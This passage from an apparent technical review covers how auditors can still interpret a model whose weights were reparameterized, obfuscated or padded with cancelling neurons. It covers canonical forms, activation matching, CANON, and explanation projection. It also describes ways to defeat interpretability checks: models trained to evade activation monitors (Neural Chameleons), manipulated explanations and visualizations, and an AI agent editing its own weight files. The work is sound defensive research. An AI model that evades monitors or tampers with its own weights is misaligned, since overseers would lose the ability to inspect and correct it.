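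Canonical forms are much better at showing that two files contain the same model than at comparing a model with its fine-tune, because a small amount of training can substantially rotate the canonical coordinates wherever singular values are close together. Close values are likely in a residual stream, which has thousands of singular values.

With rotary encoding, W_Q·W_Kᵀ determines the attention score only between a token and itself, so putting the SVD factors back into the model would change the scores at other distances. The set of allowed changes is much smaller, with one rescaling and one rotation in each plane, so the auditor can fix those directly. One convention is to rescale until the plane's query and key weights have the same overall length, then rotate the plane until its two key columns are perpendicular, with the longer one first. If the key columns then differ in length, the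 only change still allowed is a sign flip of the whole plane.

**Low precision.** *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) searches for equivalent weights that take less space on disk, so it must check whether they are still equivalent after storage. It separates changes with exactly zero measured output error from those with an error below a set tolerance. Multiplying weights by powers of two normally gives zero error, but mixing value coordinates may not, because BF16 rounds each new weight by up to about 0.4%. An auditor should therefore expect two canonical forms to agree only approximately.

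**Badly conditioned transformations.** Suppose W_V is the identity and somebody multiplies it by S = [[1, 1],[1, 1.001]]. BF16 stores 1.001 as 1, so the two columns become identical and half of the information is lost. No canonical form can recover it, and the model can't use it either, because both depend on the same stored product. A transformation this extreme usually damages the outputs, and the auditor can detect the damage by comparing logits. However, a direction with a very small singular value may disappear without noticeably changing the outputs.

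The only test on a full-size layer gave less encouraging results than the algebra suggests. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) canonicalized query and key matrices from Qwen2.5-1.5B after a change of coordinates. For a single layer, they recovered useful weights with only tens of training steps. Relearning the whole model after canonicalizing every layer seemed to be "a much harder learning problem".

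Part of that difficulty probably comes from Brown and colleagues' choice of canonical form. They multiplied the altered query matrix by U, and they acknowledge that the result still depends on the transformation. Building the factors from U, Σ and V alone removes that dependence. Qwen2.5 also uses rotary encoding, so an SVD of the query-key product is not enough to restore its attention. An auditor who uses the correct form for each part of the model does not need to relearn anything, but none of these studies tested a complete canonical form on a whole language model.

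### Matching the weights to a reference

If the auditor has a related model whose coordinates are known, the task is to find the transformation between the two models. Suppose somebody has reordered the residual coordinates and flipped some signs. The auditor runs both models on the same text, subtracts each coordinate's average and calculates the correlation between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

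The algorithm must use absolute correlations, because a coordinate with a flipped sign has a correlation of −1 with its true partner. Suppose the original model has two uncorrelated coordinates, a and b, and the altered model stores −b first and −a second. The correct pairing has a total correlation of −2 and the wrong one has a total of 0, so an algorithm using signed correlations picks the wrong one. With absolute values, the correct pairing scores 2 and the wrong one still scores 0. The sign of each matched correlation then shows whether that coordinate was flipped.

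Sweeney tested signed and absolute matching on RMSNorm models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after applying a known random relabeling. Signed matching recovered 49.4 to 49.9% of the order, while absolute matching recovered all of the order and all of the signs. This agrees with Sweeney's theorem that, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and at least two signs are negative, signed matching recovers only the coordinates whose signs did not change, however much text the auditor uses. Absolute matching needed only 22 tokens of text for TinyLlama and up to 500 for other models.

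For a general rotation, the auditor can solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem instead. If the rows of A and B are the centred activations of the altered model and the reference, the goal is the rotation R that makes ‖A·R − B‖ as small as possible. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align a model's activations across languages, gives the solution:

AᵀB = U·Σ·Vᵀ, so R = U·Vᵀ

This follows from expanding the squared distance. R affects only one term, so minimizing the distance means maximizing the trace of Rᵀ·AᵀB, which equals the trace of Σ·(Vᵀ·Rᵀ·U). The matrix in brackets is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when that matrix is the identity, which gives R = U·Vᵀ.

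Recovering a rotation takes more data than recovering a relabeling. For a residual stream with 8,192 coordinates, the auditor needs activations from more than 8,192 tokens, since fewer would leave R undetermined in some directions. If training has not changed the embedding matrix much, the auditor can instead find R from the two models' embeddings, without running either model. This works because each row of the matrix rotates with the residual stream, and Llama 3.3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens provides enough rows.

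The auditor can then check whether R only reorders coordinates and flips signs. Sweeney shows that the assignment algorithm, applied to the absolute values of R's entries, finds the signed permutation nearest to R. The average absolute value of the matched entries is 1 if R is itself a signed permutation, and lower if R mixes coordinates. For a 45-degree rotation of two coordinates, it is about 0.71. If the average is 1, the auditor can translate a list of important residual coordinates into the new numbering.

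### Matching after fine-tuning

The model under audit has usually had some training that the reference has not. The auditor should first test whether the model's coordinates have changed. Sweeney found that 96.2 to 100% of coordinates kept their index and sign in several ordinary descendants of public models. Fitting a transformation in such cases can increase error. When Sweeney moved an SAE from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematics version, the SAE's normalized reconstruction error was 0.673 with the coordinates left alone, 0.942 with a fitted signed permutation, and 1.115 with a fitted rotation.

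A fit with many negative signs doesn't prove that somebody flipped the signs. Sweeney shuffled the tokens of one model so that its activations no longer corresponded to the other's, and the fit still gave negative signs to 49.7% of the coordinates. An auditor should therefore fit the transformation on one set of texts and test it on another.

Evidence on models that are both relabeled and fine-tuned is mixed. In one test, Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on different tasks and averaged their weights, which works only if both copies use the same coordinates. The averaged model classified news articles with 91.2% accuracy. Relabeling one copy first reduced accuracy to 27.0%, and then matching the copies before averaging restored it to 91.3%.

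In a harder test, Sweeney relabeled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B differently at the start of each of nine fine-tuning runs and then tried to match them across 18 pairs of runs. After 1,500 training steps, matching the final models directly recovered 60.3% of coordinates on average. Matching each final model to the base model and combining the two results recovered only 11.4%, which is a problem for an auditor whose only reference is the public base model.

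Intermediate checkpoints helped in that case. Matching each saved checkpoint to the next and combining the steps recovered 91.1%. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, this method recovered 66.9%, slightly less than the 70.3% from direct matching, because an error at one step carries into every later step. In the worst Llama run, two bad steps out of 750 reduced recovery to 0.29%.

All of these matches used activations. An auditor with both models' weights can also compare the weights directly. The best evidence that this works comes from attempts to disguise the weights.

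### Evidence from on-device protection

Companies that put a proprietary model on a customer's device want to stop the customer from copying it. Some devices have a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the customer cannot inspect, but it is too slow to run a whole model. So several schemes disguise the weights, let the ordinary graphics chip do the large multiplications, and correct the results inside the protected area. The customer can see the disguised weights and usually also has the public model that the company fine-tuned.

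According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study, *Game of Arrows*, showed that five widely used disguise schemes reorder and rescale the weight vectors but leave their directions unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the directions only slightly, so the study could match the disguised vectors to those of the public model. It then proposed a stronger scheme that hides the directions.

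Liu and colleagues recovered the weights from that scheme as well, using only the disguised weights and the public checkpoint. Across six combinations of model and task, they correctly matched 99.92 to 100% of the vectors. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs. On one BERT classifier, a disguise that required more computation reduced that agreement to 48.05%, but they could still match 99.98% of the vectors.

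Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why so many schemes share this weakness. They show that the earlier schemes combine operations of four kinds: reordering, rescaling, adding a sparse mask and adding a low-rank mask. None of these combinations hides enough of the weights' resemblance to the public model. Zhou and colleagues also designed a scheme with two further operations, and their recovery method did no better against it, on average, than an attacker who could only query the model. But they did not adapt the method to the new scheme, and they do not claim it is secure in general.

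These results are mostly encouraging for an auditor. The schemes can distort a model's weights in ways that would otherwise ruin its outputs, because the protected area corrects the results afterwards. A supplier who delivers an ordinary checkpoint has no protected area and can use only changes that cancel within the network. If a public checkpoint is enough to undo the schemes' stronger distortions, it should also be enough to undo a reordering or rescaling of neurons, even after fine-tuning.

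The comparison is less useful for dense changes of coordinates. On-device schemes mostly avoid them because correcting the results would take too much computation, but a dense change between W_V and W_O adds no computation when the model runs. For a change of this kind, the auditor can compare the products W_V·W_O, which stay the same.

### Models that were trained independently

Sometimes the auditor has no related checkpoint, only a tool built for a model that somebody else trained from scratch. The two models then compute different functions, so no symmetry maps one to the other.

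Sweeney proves that there is no canonical way to map one model's coordinates to another's from their functions alone. Relabeling the second model's coordinates does not change its function, so a method that uses only the two functions must give the same mapping before and after the relabeling. But a correct mapping changes with the labels, so the method must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. No amount of behavioural testing is enough to find the mapping, so an auditor has to look at weights or activations.

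With activations, a rotation sometimes works well. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, each trained from a different random start, then trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the others. The average explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer. After a single Procrustes rotation of each other copy's activations, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

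McCann's conclusion that independently trained models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates is stronger than the evidence supports. Explained variance measures only how well the SAE reproduces its input, and in a smaller model McCann found that random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A better test is whether each feature is active on the same text in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two copies was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Many features were therefore still active on different text, and an auditor who reused their labels would often be wrong.

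McCann also tried to align the weights of the smaller models but failed by a wide margin. McCann did not test any model with 10 billion parameters or more. Sweeney found a much weaker relationship between the larger Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a fitted rotation explained only 14.6% of the variance on new text.

Rotations seem to preserve broad concepts. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched sentences between models trained separately on different languages. Only 0.2% of matches were correct without alignment, but 88.7% were correct after a single rotation. More flexible maps had lower reconstruction error but found fewer correct matches, apparently because they distorted the angles between vectors. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor reason to choose a more flexible map.

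Steering vectors can also work after being transferred to another model. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared vectors translated by a Procrustes rotation with vectors fitted directly on the target model, and the translated ones scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of how faithfully they steered it. As a safeguard, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits the rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others. An auditor who borrows a tool from an unrelated model should do the same, and should treat its findings as leads to check by other means.

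## Checking for added parts and rewritten computation

Canonical forms and matching undo a change of coordinates, but they cannot remove added neurons that cancel each other out or restore a computation that somebody has replaced.

Added parts are easier to detect because they often leave a pattern that an auditor can search for. Rewritten computation may not leave one, so the auditor has to know which readings must be the same in any two networks that behave the same.

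### Neurons that cancel each other out

The best-documented case comes from watermarking. A company trains a secret message, the watermark, into a model's weights or activations so it can later prove ownership of a stolen copy. The program that reads the watermark is a carried-over tool, because the owner decides where to look before the thief has the model. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that adding neurons that left the model's outputs unchanged defeated nine published schemes. Their remedy recovered the watermark only when the defender had the original model.

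Jiang, Yu and colleagues (March 2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, developed a more thorough remedy called CANON for convolutional networks, which process images. A channel in such a network has the same role as a neuron. It produces one set of activations, which later layers multiply by their weights. CANON looks for channels that do nothing and channels that are scaled copies of one another.

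1. Trace the network to find which layers read each channel.
2. Run the model on a fixed set of test inputs. For each input, record how active each channel is and whether it is on or off.
3. Group the channels that are on for exactly the same inputs.
4. Within each group, check whether the channels' activations stay in a fixed ratio from one input to the next.
5. For each set of scaled copies, add up the outgoing weights, multiplying each by its channel's ratio. If the total is close to zero in every layer that reads the set, delete the set. Otherwise merge it into one channel with the combined weight.
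6. Rewrite every layer that reads these channels to fit the new arrangement.

For example, suppose somebody has added a cancelling pair, 4·ReLU(x + 2) and −0.4·ReLU(10x + 20), to the toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1). An auditor runs the network on four inputs.

| Neuron | Outgoing weight | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(3x) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
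| ReLU(x + 2) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| ReLU(10x + 20) | −0.4 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 |

The third and fourth neurons are on for the same three inputs, and the fourth's activation is always ten times the third's. Their contributions to the output cancel because 4 + 10 × (−0.4) = 0, so the auditor can delete both and is left with f.

The method needs enough test inputs. If x = 2 is the only one, all four neurons are on and any two of them appear proportional. Merging all four into the first neuron would give it a weight of 11/6, which produces the right output at x = 2 but 2.75 instead of 3 at x = 0.5. CANON therefore accepts a ratio only if it holds over a minimum number of inputs.

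### Keeping the rest of the network consistent

In a real network, several layers may read the same channels, and a pair that cancels in one layer may not cancel in another. If a second layer read the pair above with weights 4 and 0, deleting the pair would change that layer's result. Step 5 therefore requires the total to be close to zero in every layer that reads the set.

Jiang and colleagues write each merger as y = M·y′, where y contains the old channel activations and y′ the new, shorter list. A layer that computed W·y can then apply the weights W·M to y′, because W·(M·y′) = (W·M)·y′. For the pair in the toy network, M is a column containing 1 and 10, and W is a row containing 4 and −0.4. Their product is 0, the same sum as before.

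Many networks also add the outputs of two branches channel by channel. If the auditor removed channel 5 from only one branch, every later channel in that branch would be added to the wrong channel in the other. CANON therefore gives all branches that meet at an addition the same arrangement. If a network instead places the branches' channels side by side, each branch can keep its own arrangement, and M consists of one block per branch.

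### How much CANON recovered

Jiang and colleagues tested four convolutional networks, nine watermark schemes and five kinds of edit. The edits left accuracy unchanged but lowered the watermark readings to about chance. CANON restored the original reading in every case, usually in around ten seconds. It removed nothing from unedited networks, so an auditor could run it routinely on networks like these.

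However, the perfect score depends on having the clean model. Jiang and colleagues confirmed each recovery by pairing the recovered channels with those of the owner's original model. When they read the watermark from the recovered weights without this pairing, eight of the nine schemes scored between 0.33 and 0.61 in the main tests, where 0.5 is about chance. The ninth scored roughly 0.90 to 0.99.

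These scores can be low even when CANON has removed the added channels, because the edits also reordered and rescaled the channels, and CANON cannot determine the original order. When Jiang and colleagues left out the reordering and rescaling, the direct reading rose to 1.00 for several schemes under the simpler edits.

An owner in a copyright dispute has the original model, but an auditor who receives a stranger's fine-tune has at most the public base model. The fine-tune's weights no longer match the base model's exactly, so the auditor would need the looser matching methods that work after fine-tuning. Once the useless neurons are removed, the auditor can re-fit a probe without a reference model.

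The networks in these tests were small, and most classified handwritten digits. A large language model may contain near-copies that arose in ordinary training, so false alarms may occur there even though none occurred in these tests. CANON can also miss neurons that cancel out only in a larger combination.

### Applying the method to transformers

CANON does not carry a rearrangement of channels through attention or LayerNorm. It therefore does not cover rearrangements of a transformer's residual stream, since every block reads the stream through a normalization layer.

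MLP neurons are a more promising target because they sit between two matrices inside one block, so an auditor can merge them without crossing a barrier. The auditor could record every neuron's activations on a few thousand tokens, look for neurons whose activations stay in a fixed ratio, and add up their rows of W_down. Step 3 would need to change because smooth functions such as SiLU are almost never exactly zero, which leaves the neurons without a clear off state. Comparing activations by absolute cosine similarity would work instead, since it equals 1 for scaled copies.

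The same idea extends to attention heads. Two heads that always have the same attention weights act as one head whose value-output product, W_V·W_O, is the sum of theirs. An auditor could therefore group heads by their attention weights on a test text, add up the products within each group and delete any group whose total is zero. Jiang and colleagues tested neither of these extensions.

An easier first check is to compare the model's configuration file with that of the public base model. Added neurons make an MLP wider, which the comparison would show, unless someone has overwritten idle neurons instead.

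### Networks that agree only on realistic inputs

Cancelling neurons preserve the output for every input, but no auditor can test every input. Most possible inputs never occur in practice; nearly every random grid of pixels, for example, looks like noise. Two networks can produce the same outputs on all realistic images and still differ on other inputs.

Two networks that agree on every possible input have the same gradient explanations, but if they agree only on the data, their explanations can differ. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, that are always equal in the data. The models 2a and 2b give the same output on all the data, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each component of the gradient describes how the output would change if one input changed and the other did not, which never happens in the data.

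Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, assumed that realistic inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space. They proved that for any classifier and any chosen explanation, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface but has a gradient close to that explanation. The mean squared difference between the gradient and the explanation is at most d/D when the entries of both are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

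The outputs on the surface determine the gradient only along the surface's d directions, which leaves the gradient free in the other D − d directions. Each small colour image in the CIFAR-10 dataset contains 3,072 numbers, so the bound would be about 0.01 if realistic images varied in only 30 directions. Anders and colleagues confirmed the effect on image classifiers, whose accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

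### Projecting explanations onto the data

The proof also points to a defence. Anders and colleagues project the gradient at each input onto the tangent space, keeping only the part that lies in directions in which one can move a tiny distance and stay on the surface of realistic data. Two classifiers that agree on the surface change at the same rate along it, so their projected gradients are equal. In the example with a and b, the only tangent direction is the one in which both inputs increase equally, and both gradients project to (1, 1).

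Anders and colleagues also give the example of a classifier that a bank uses to decide on loans. It gives a weight of 0.9 to gender, 0.1 to income and 0 to taxes paid, where taxes are always 40% of income. Other classifiers make the same decision about every real applicant, although their gradients point mostly to income and taxes. These gradients differ from the original only along the direction (0, 0.4, −1), and real applicants never differ from each other along that direction. Removing each gradient's component in that direction gives about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), which makes the reliance on gender visible again.

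The projection also discards some real differences. The models 2a and 2b use different inputs, and they would give different outputs if a and b were ever unequal. A projected gradient is therefore good evidence about which realistic changes affect the output, but not about which inputs the model uses.

Estimating the tangent space is the hard part. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. Images in CIFAR-10 had too few close neighbours for this, so they trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and rebuilds it) and took the directions in which its output varied most. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. After projection, the explanations of the original and altered classifiers looked alike, and explanations were considerably harder to manipulate directly. Anders and colleagues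 left language to future work. The method does not transfer easily to text because tokens are discrete, so there is no tiny step from one real prompt to another.

### A defence against changed inputs

An earlier paper by an overlapping group studied a fixed network and changed the input slightly instead. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, proved a limit on how far the direction of the gradient can turn between two nearby inputs with the same output:

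change in direction ≤ (largest curvature) × (distance between the inputs)

Curvature here means the curvature of the surface on which the network's output stays constant, and distance is measured along that surface. ReLU networks have very large curvature because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. When its input moves from −0.01 to 0.01, its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU, and its parameter β sets how sharply it bends. With β = 1, the same change in input moves its slope only from about 0.498 to 0.502. Dombrowski and colleagues show that the curvature of a softplus network is at most β·C, where C depends on the weights.

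Their defence is to compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus, with β around 1, instead of ReLU. In their tests, this recovered the original explanations of manipulated images and took no more computation than an ordinary gradient.

This protection is weak for an audit of changed weights. C depends on the weights, so whoever controls them also affects the bound. The explanation also describes the smoothed copy, which may behave differently from the network the supplier delivered. An auditor should smooth the explanation to guard against altered inputs and project it to guard against altered weights.

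### Visualizations, circuits and monitors

Like attributions, feature visualizations can change while a network's performance stays about the same. A feature visualization shows what a unit responds to, using either a generated image that activates the unit strongly or real images that do. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that changes to a network's weights can alter both kinds of visualization while reducing accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, by less than 1%. Visual circuits were partly robust to these changes, but changes aimed at the circuits themselves reduced the correlation between attribution scores from nearly perfect to about 0.6.

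A drop of just under 1% could mean several hundred more wrong answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. These altered networks are therefore only roughly equivalent to the originals. An auditor could detect the change by comparing outputs, but only with access to the original network.

In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) trained language models to evade activation monitors. The models also evaded monitors that they had not been trained against and that the researchers fitted to the final weights afterwards. Re-fitting a probe is therefore not enough when somebody has trained the model to hide what the probe is meant to detect, although it is enough to deal with a rotation.

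### What equal outputs do guarantee

The strongest guarantee concerns the last layer. In a language model, the output matrix Λ multiplies the final vector h to produce the logits. Suppose a second model has the output matrix Λ* and the final vector h*, and gives the same logits on every tested input:

Λ*·h* = Λ·h

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that h* is then an invertible linear function of h. If the vectors have d coordinates, choose d tokens whose rows of Λ are linearly independent. Under the theorem's conditions, the same tokens' rows of Λ* are independent too. Put these rows into square matrices Λ_d and Λ*_d, and solve for h*:

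h* = (Λ*_d)⁻¹·Λ_d·h

The matrix that multiplies h is the same for every input. For example, suppose two tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If h is (1, 2), the logits are 1 and 2, and the only vector h* that gives the same logits in the second model is (1, 1). For any h, h* is (h₁, h₂ − h₁). If the output layer has biases, h* can also differ by a constant shift, which makes the relation affine.

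The theorem has three conditions: both models' final vectors have d coordinates, the first model's vectors on the tested inputs span all d dimensions, and both output matrices have rank d. For Llama 3.3 70B, where d is 8,192, an auditor would have to compare logits on at least 8,192 tokens, and in practice on many more tokens from varied text. The toy network f does not meet the last condition because it has two hidden values but only one output.

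If the models agree on probabilities but not on logits, the same conclusion holds as long as the differences between one row of the output matrix and each of the others span all d dimensions. This condition is slightly stronger because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

As with other invertible changes of coordinates, a linear probe re-fitted without a penalty performs as well as before, and so does a probe that uses all products of two coordinates. Ridge probes and SAEs have no such guarantee. In one of the paper's tests, a full quadratic probe gave the same scores after a change of coordinates to within 0.00000000002. A probe restricted to 50 products failed, with an R² of −18.3, where always predicting the average would score 0.

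The guarantee is of limited use to an auditor because it covers the reading that adds least to the outputs. Since Λ has rank d, one can calculate the final vector h from the logits, so a linear probe on h is a weighted sum of logits and cannot find anything that the full list of logits does not contain. The probe may still be convenient, since sampled text reveals much less than the logits do.

### When the outputs are only nearly equal

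Fine-tuning and low-precision storage make exact equality rare, so *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also proves an approximate version. If the root mean square distance between the two models' logit vectors, taken over the inputs, is at most ε, then some linear map predicts the second model's final vectors from the first model's with a root mean square error of at most ε/σ. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.1. If σ is tiny, the bound is too large to be of much use.

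Logits can differ substantially even when probabilities are nearly the same. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their output distributions can be practically the same, but the token's logit relative to that of a likely token differs by about 7. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that models with nearly identical output distributions can have dissimilar representations. To use the bound, an auditor has to compare logits, including those of unlikely tokens.

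### Why earlier layers are not covered

The proof works because the output matrix is linear and lets an auditor recover the final vector from the logits. But the rest of the network after a middle layer is a nonlinear function that can map many different activations to the same output.

Suppose a network has to output x². One version stores x in a middle layer and squares it later, while a second stores |x| and squares that. Their outputs are equal for every x, but a probe for whether x is negative works perfectly on the first version's middle layer and cannot work on the second's, because |x| does not contain the sign of x. Re-fitting the probe does not help. The difference in probe results reflects a real difference in what the two networks represent, not a mistake by the auditor.

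*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* leaves middle layers as an open problem, but it offers a way to compare two models without assuming that all their activations correspond. The auditor keeps only the directions that a chosen set of probes uses, then fits a map between the two models along those directions using unlabelled text. With 11 probes moved from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for jailbreak attempts to 0.97 for sentiment. Both models came from ordinary training, so these figures do not measure how well the method would work on a deliberately rewritten model.

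### Several circuits for one behaviour

An auditor can also find more than one correct-looking circuit in a single model. Suppose three attention heads each add +1 to a score when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular, and the model picks a plural verb if the total is positive. Any one of the heads gives the right verb by itself, as does any pair or all three together. Seven sets of heads therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and the three single-head sets have no head in common.

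The behaviour survives both when an auditor keeps only head 1 and when they remove only head 1, so the first test suggests that head 1 is the whole circuit and the second suggests that it is irrelevant. An auditor who has found one sufficient circuit should remove it and search again until the behaviour disappears. Here the search would find all three heads after three rounds.

Trained networks do have this kind of redundancy. Schiffman (February 2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, lists the non-identifiability of circuits among the known ways in which behaviour leaves a network's internals undetermined. The paper studies three small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 53. A network can solve this task by giving each possible answer c the score

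cos(2πk·(a + b − c)/53)

for some whole number k. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, whichever k from 1 to 26 the network uses, so 26 different frequencies all work. Schiffman's three networks used different frequencies, and each used more than the one it needed.

A description of the exact frequencies would fit one network but not another that behaves the same. The more general description, that the network adds by rotating, is true of all three, so it is safer for an audit report as long as it still answers the auditor's question.

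### Cores shared by independently trained models

Schiffman's method looks for this more general level automatically. It searches a layer for a core, a small set of directions that the model both uses and needs for a particular task.

Let the rows of H be the layer's activations on many inputs, with the average subtracted, and let the rows of J be the derivatives of the task's outputs with respect to those activations. The method takes the SVD of H·Jᵀ, keeps the leading directions and maps them back into the activation space. The core includes a direction only if the activations vary along it and the outputs respond to it. Schiffman then tests whether keeping only the core preserves performance and whether removing it reduces performance to about chance.

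The first step does not depend on the coordinates. If somebody changes the activations to H·G, the derivatives become J·(G⁻¹)ᵀ, and G cancels in the product:

(H·G)·(G⁻¹·Jᵀ) = H·Jᵀ

The tests that keep or remove the core use an orthogonal projection, so they are guaranteed to give the same result only if G is a rotation or reflection, with or without an overall scale, which doesn't affect the projection. This is enough for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model.

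In the simplest experiment, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different random starts to predict a sequence with four possible states. The learned weights had almost nothing in common. The method found a three-dimensional core within each network's 64-dimensional activations, and the cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a linear change of coordinates, the activity in one core predicted the activity in another with correlations of about 0.99.

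The result also held for some behaviours of full-size language models. In six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. Reversing the activations along that direction made the models choose the wrong verb form. A harder task, working out who receives an object in a sentence, involved two larger cores at different points in the model. A linear map connected the two cores, and it transferred between model families.

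The size of a core is less stable than its function. When Schiffman continued training the addition networks with weight decay, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions that was enough for the task stayed the same, but the number that had to be removed to make the network fail rose. Weight decay favours larger cores because spreading a calculation over several frequencies lowers the sum of the squared weights. One frequency with an amplitude of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while two with amplitudes of 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. A larger core than expected is therefore not enough to show that somebody has tampered with the model.

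Cores are useful for checking a mechanism the auditor already knows about. If verb agreement in a delivered model no longer depended on one direction, that would be a reason to investigate further. But the method needs a specific output to differentiate, so it cannot search for a hidden aim the auditor has not thought of. All of Schiffman's networks also came from ordinary training. The two networks that output x² show that the behaviour does not require the usual core, and nobody has yet tested whether a core survives training meant to remove it.

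## Judging whether training, or the model itself, could cause such a change

A model's internals can change without anyone deciding to change them. Training changes nearly every weight at every step, and part of that change could be along a symmetry. Training can also push a model to represent a concept differently, for instance if the developer penalizes high scores on a detector. An AI agent with write access to the weight files can make any edit a person could.

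An auditor can treat the model as another untrusted developer, so the same remedies apply. Training is harder to judge because it may cause such a change without anyone intending it.

### A quantity that gradient training conserves

Take one head's value and output matrices. The loss depends on them only through their product M = W_V·W_O. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to M. By the chain rule, the gradient is D·W_Oᵀ for W_V and W_Vᵀ·D for W_O. Gradient flow is an idealized kind of training with infinitely small steps, in which

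dW_V/dt = −D·W_Oᵀ and dW_O/dt = −W_Vᵀ·D

The product rule then gives

d(W_Vᵀ·W_V)/dt = −W_O·Dᵀ·W_V − W_Vᵀ·D·W_Oᵀ

Working out the derivative of W_O·W_Oᵀ gives exactly the same expression. The difference between the two therefore never changes:

C = W_Vᵀ·W_V − W_O·W_Oᵀ = constant

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the imbalance. The derivation puts no condition on D, so the result holds for any training data and any loss that depends only on the outputs.

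For each ReLU neuron, gradient flow conserves the squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights. This difference is 3² − 2² = 5 for neuron 1 of the toy network, 2·ReLU(3x), and 30² − 0.2² = 899.96 for the rescaled version, 0.2·ReLU(30x). So gradient flow starting from the original can never reach the rescaled version, even though the two compute the same function.

Conservation of C still allows some changes of coordinates. If C is zero, for example, any rotation between W_V and W_O leaves it at zero. Gradient flow never moves the weights directly along such a rotation, because the loss is constant in that direction and the gradient is perpendicular to any direction in which the loss is constant. But a net rotation can build up over a long path, much as a car can end up further to one side although its wheels never roll sideways. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof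 by Marcotte and colleagues that a product of two matrices has no other independent conserved quantity, so no further law of this kind rules out the net rotation.

Reordering MLP neurons, by contrast, happens in one jump. To swap two neurons in small steps, training would have to move each neuron's weights to the other's values, and the intermediate networks would generally compute a different function.

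### How practical training loosens the rule

Real optimizers take finite steps, usually with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, gives the exact effect of one step on Δ = ‖A‖² − ‖B‖², where A and B are the paired matrices:

Δ_new = (1 − ηω)²·Δ − 2η(1 − ηω)·F + η²·Q

Here η is the learning rate and ω is the weight decay. If the optimizer moves A and B against the directions U_A and U_B, then F = ⟨A, U_A⟩ − ⟨B, U_B⟩ and Q = ‖U_A‖² − ‖U_B‖². The angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and summing the results.

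For plain gradient descent, F is zero because enlarging one matrix and shrinking the other in proportion does not change the loss. Without weight decay, only the small term η²·Q remains. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which generally makes F nonzero.

Two scalar weights illustrate the difference. Let a = 3 and b = 2, and let the loss be (ab − 5)²/2, so the gradients are 2 for a and 3 for b. The table shows one step with η = 0.01. Its last row shows weight decay alone, with ηω = 0.01.

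| Step | a | b | a² − b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Plain gradient descent | 2.98 | 1.97 | 4.9995 |
| Adam, first step | 2.99 | 1.99 | 4.98 |
| Weight decay alone | 2.97 | 1.98 | 4.9005 |

An Adam step changes the imbalance 40 times as much as a plain gradient descent step. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the total drift under plain gradient descent, but leaves it about the same under Adam.

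Weight decay reduces the imbalance but leaves the ratio of a to b at 1.5. Kim concludes that decay cannot restore balance by itself. It can when combined with plain gradient descent, provided the loss keeps the product ab from shrinking. If ab stays at 6 while a² − b² falls to 0.05, the ratio falls to about 1.004.

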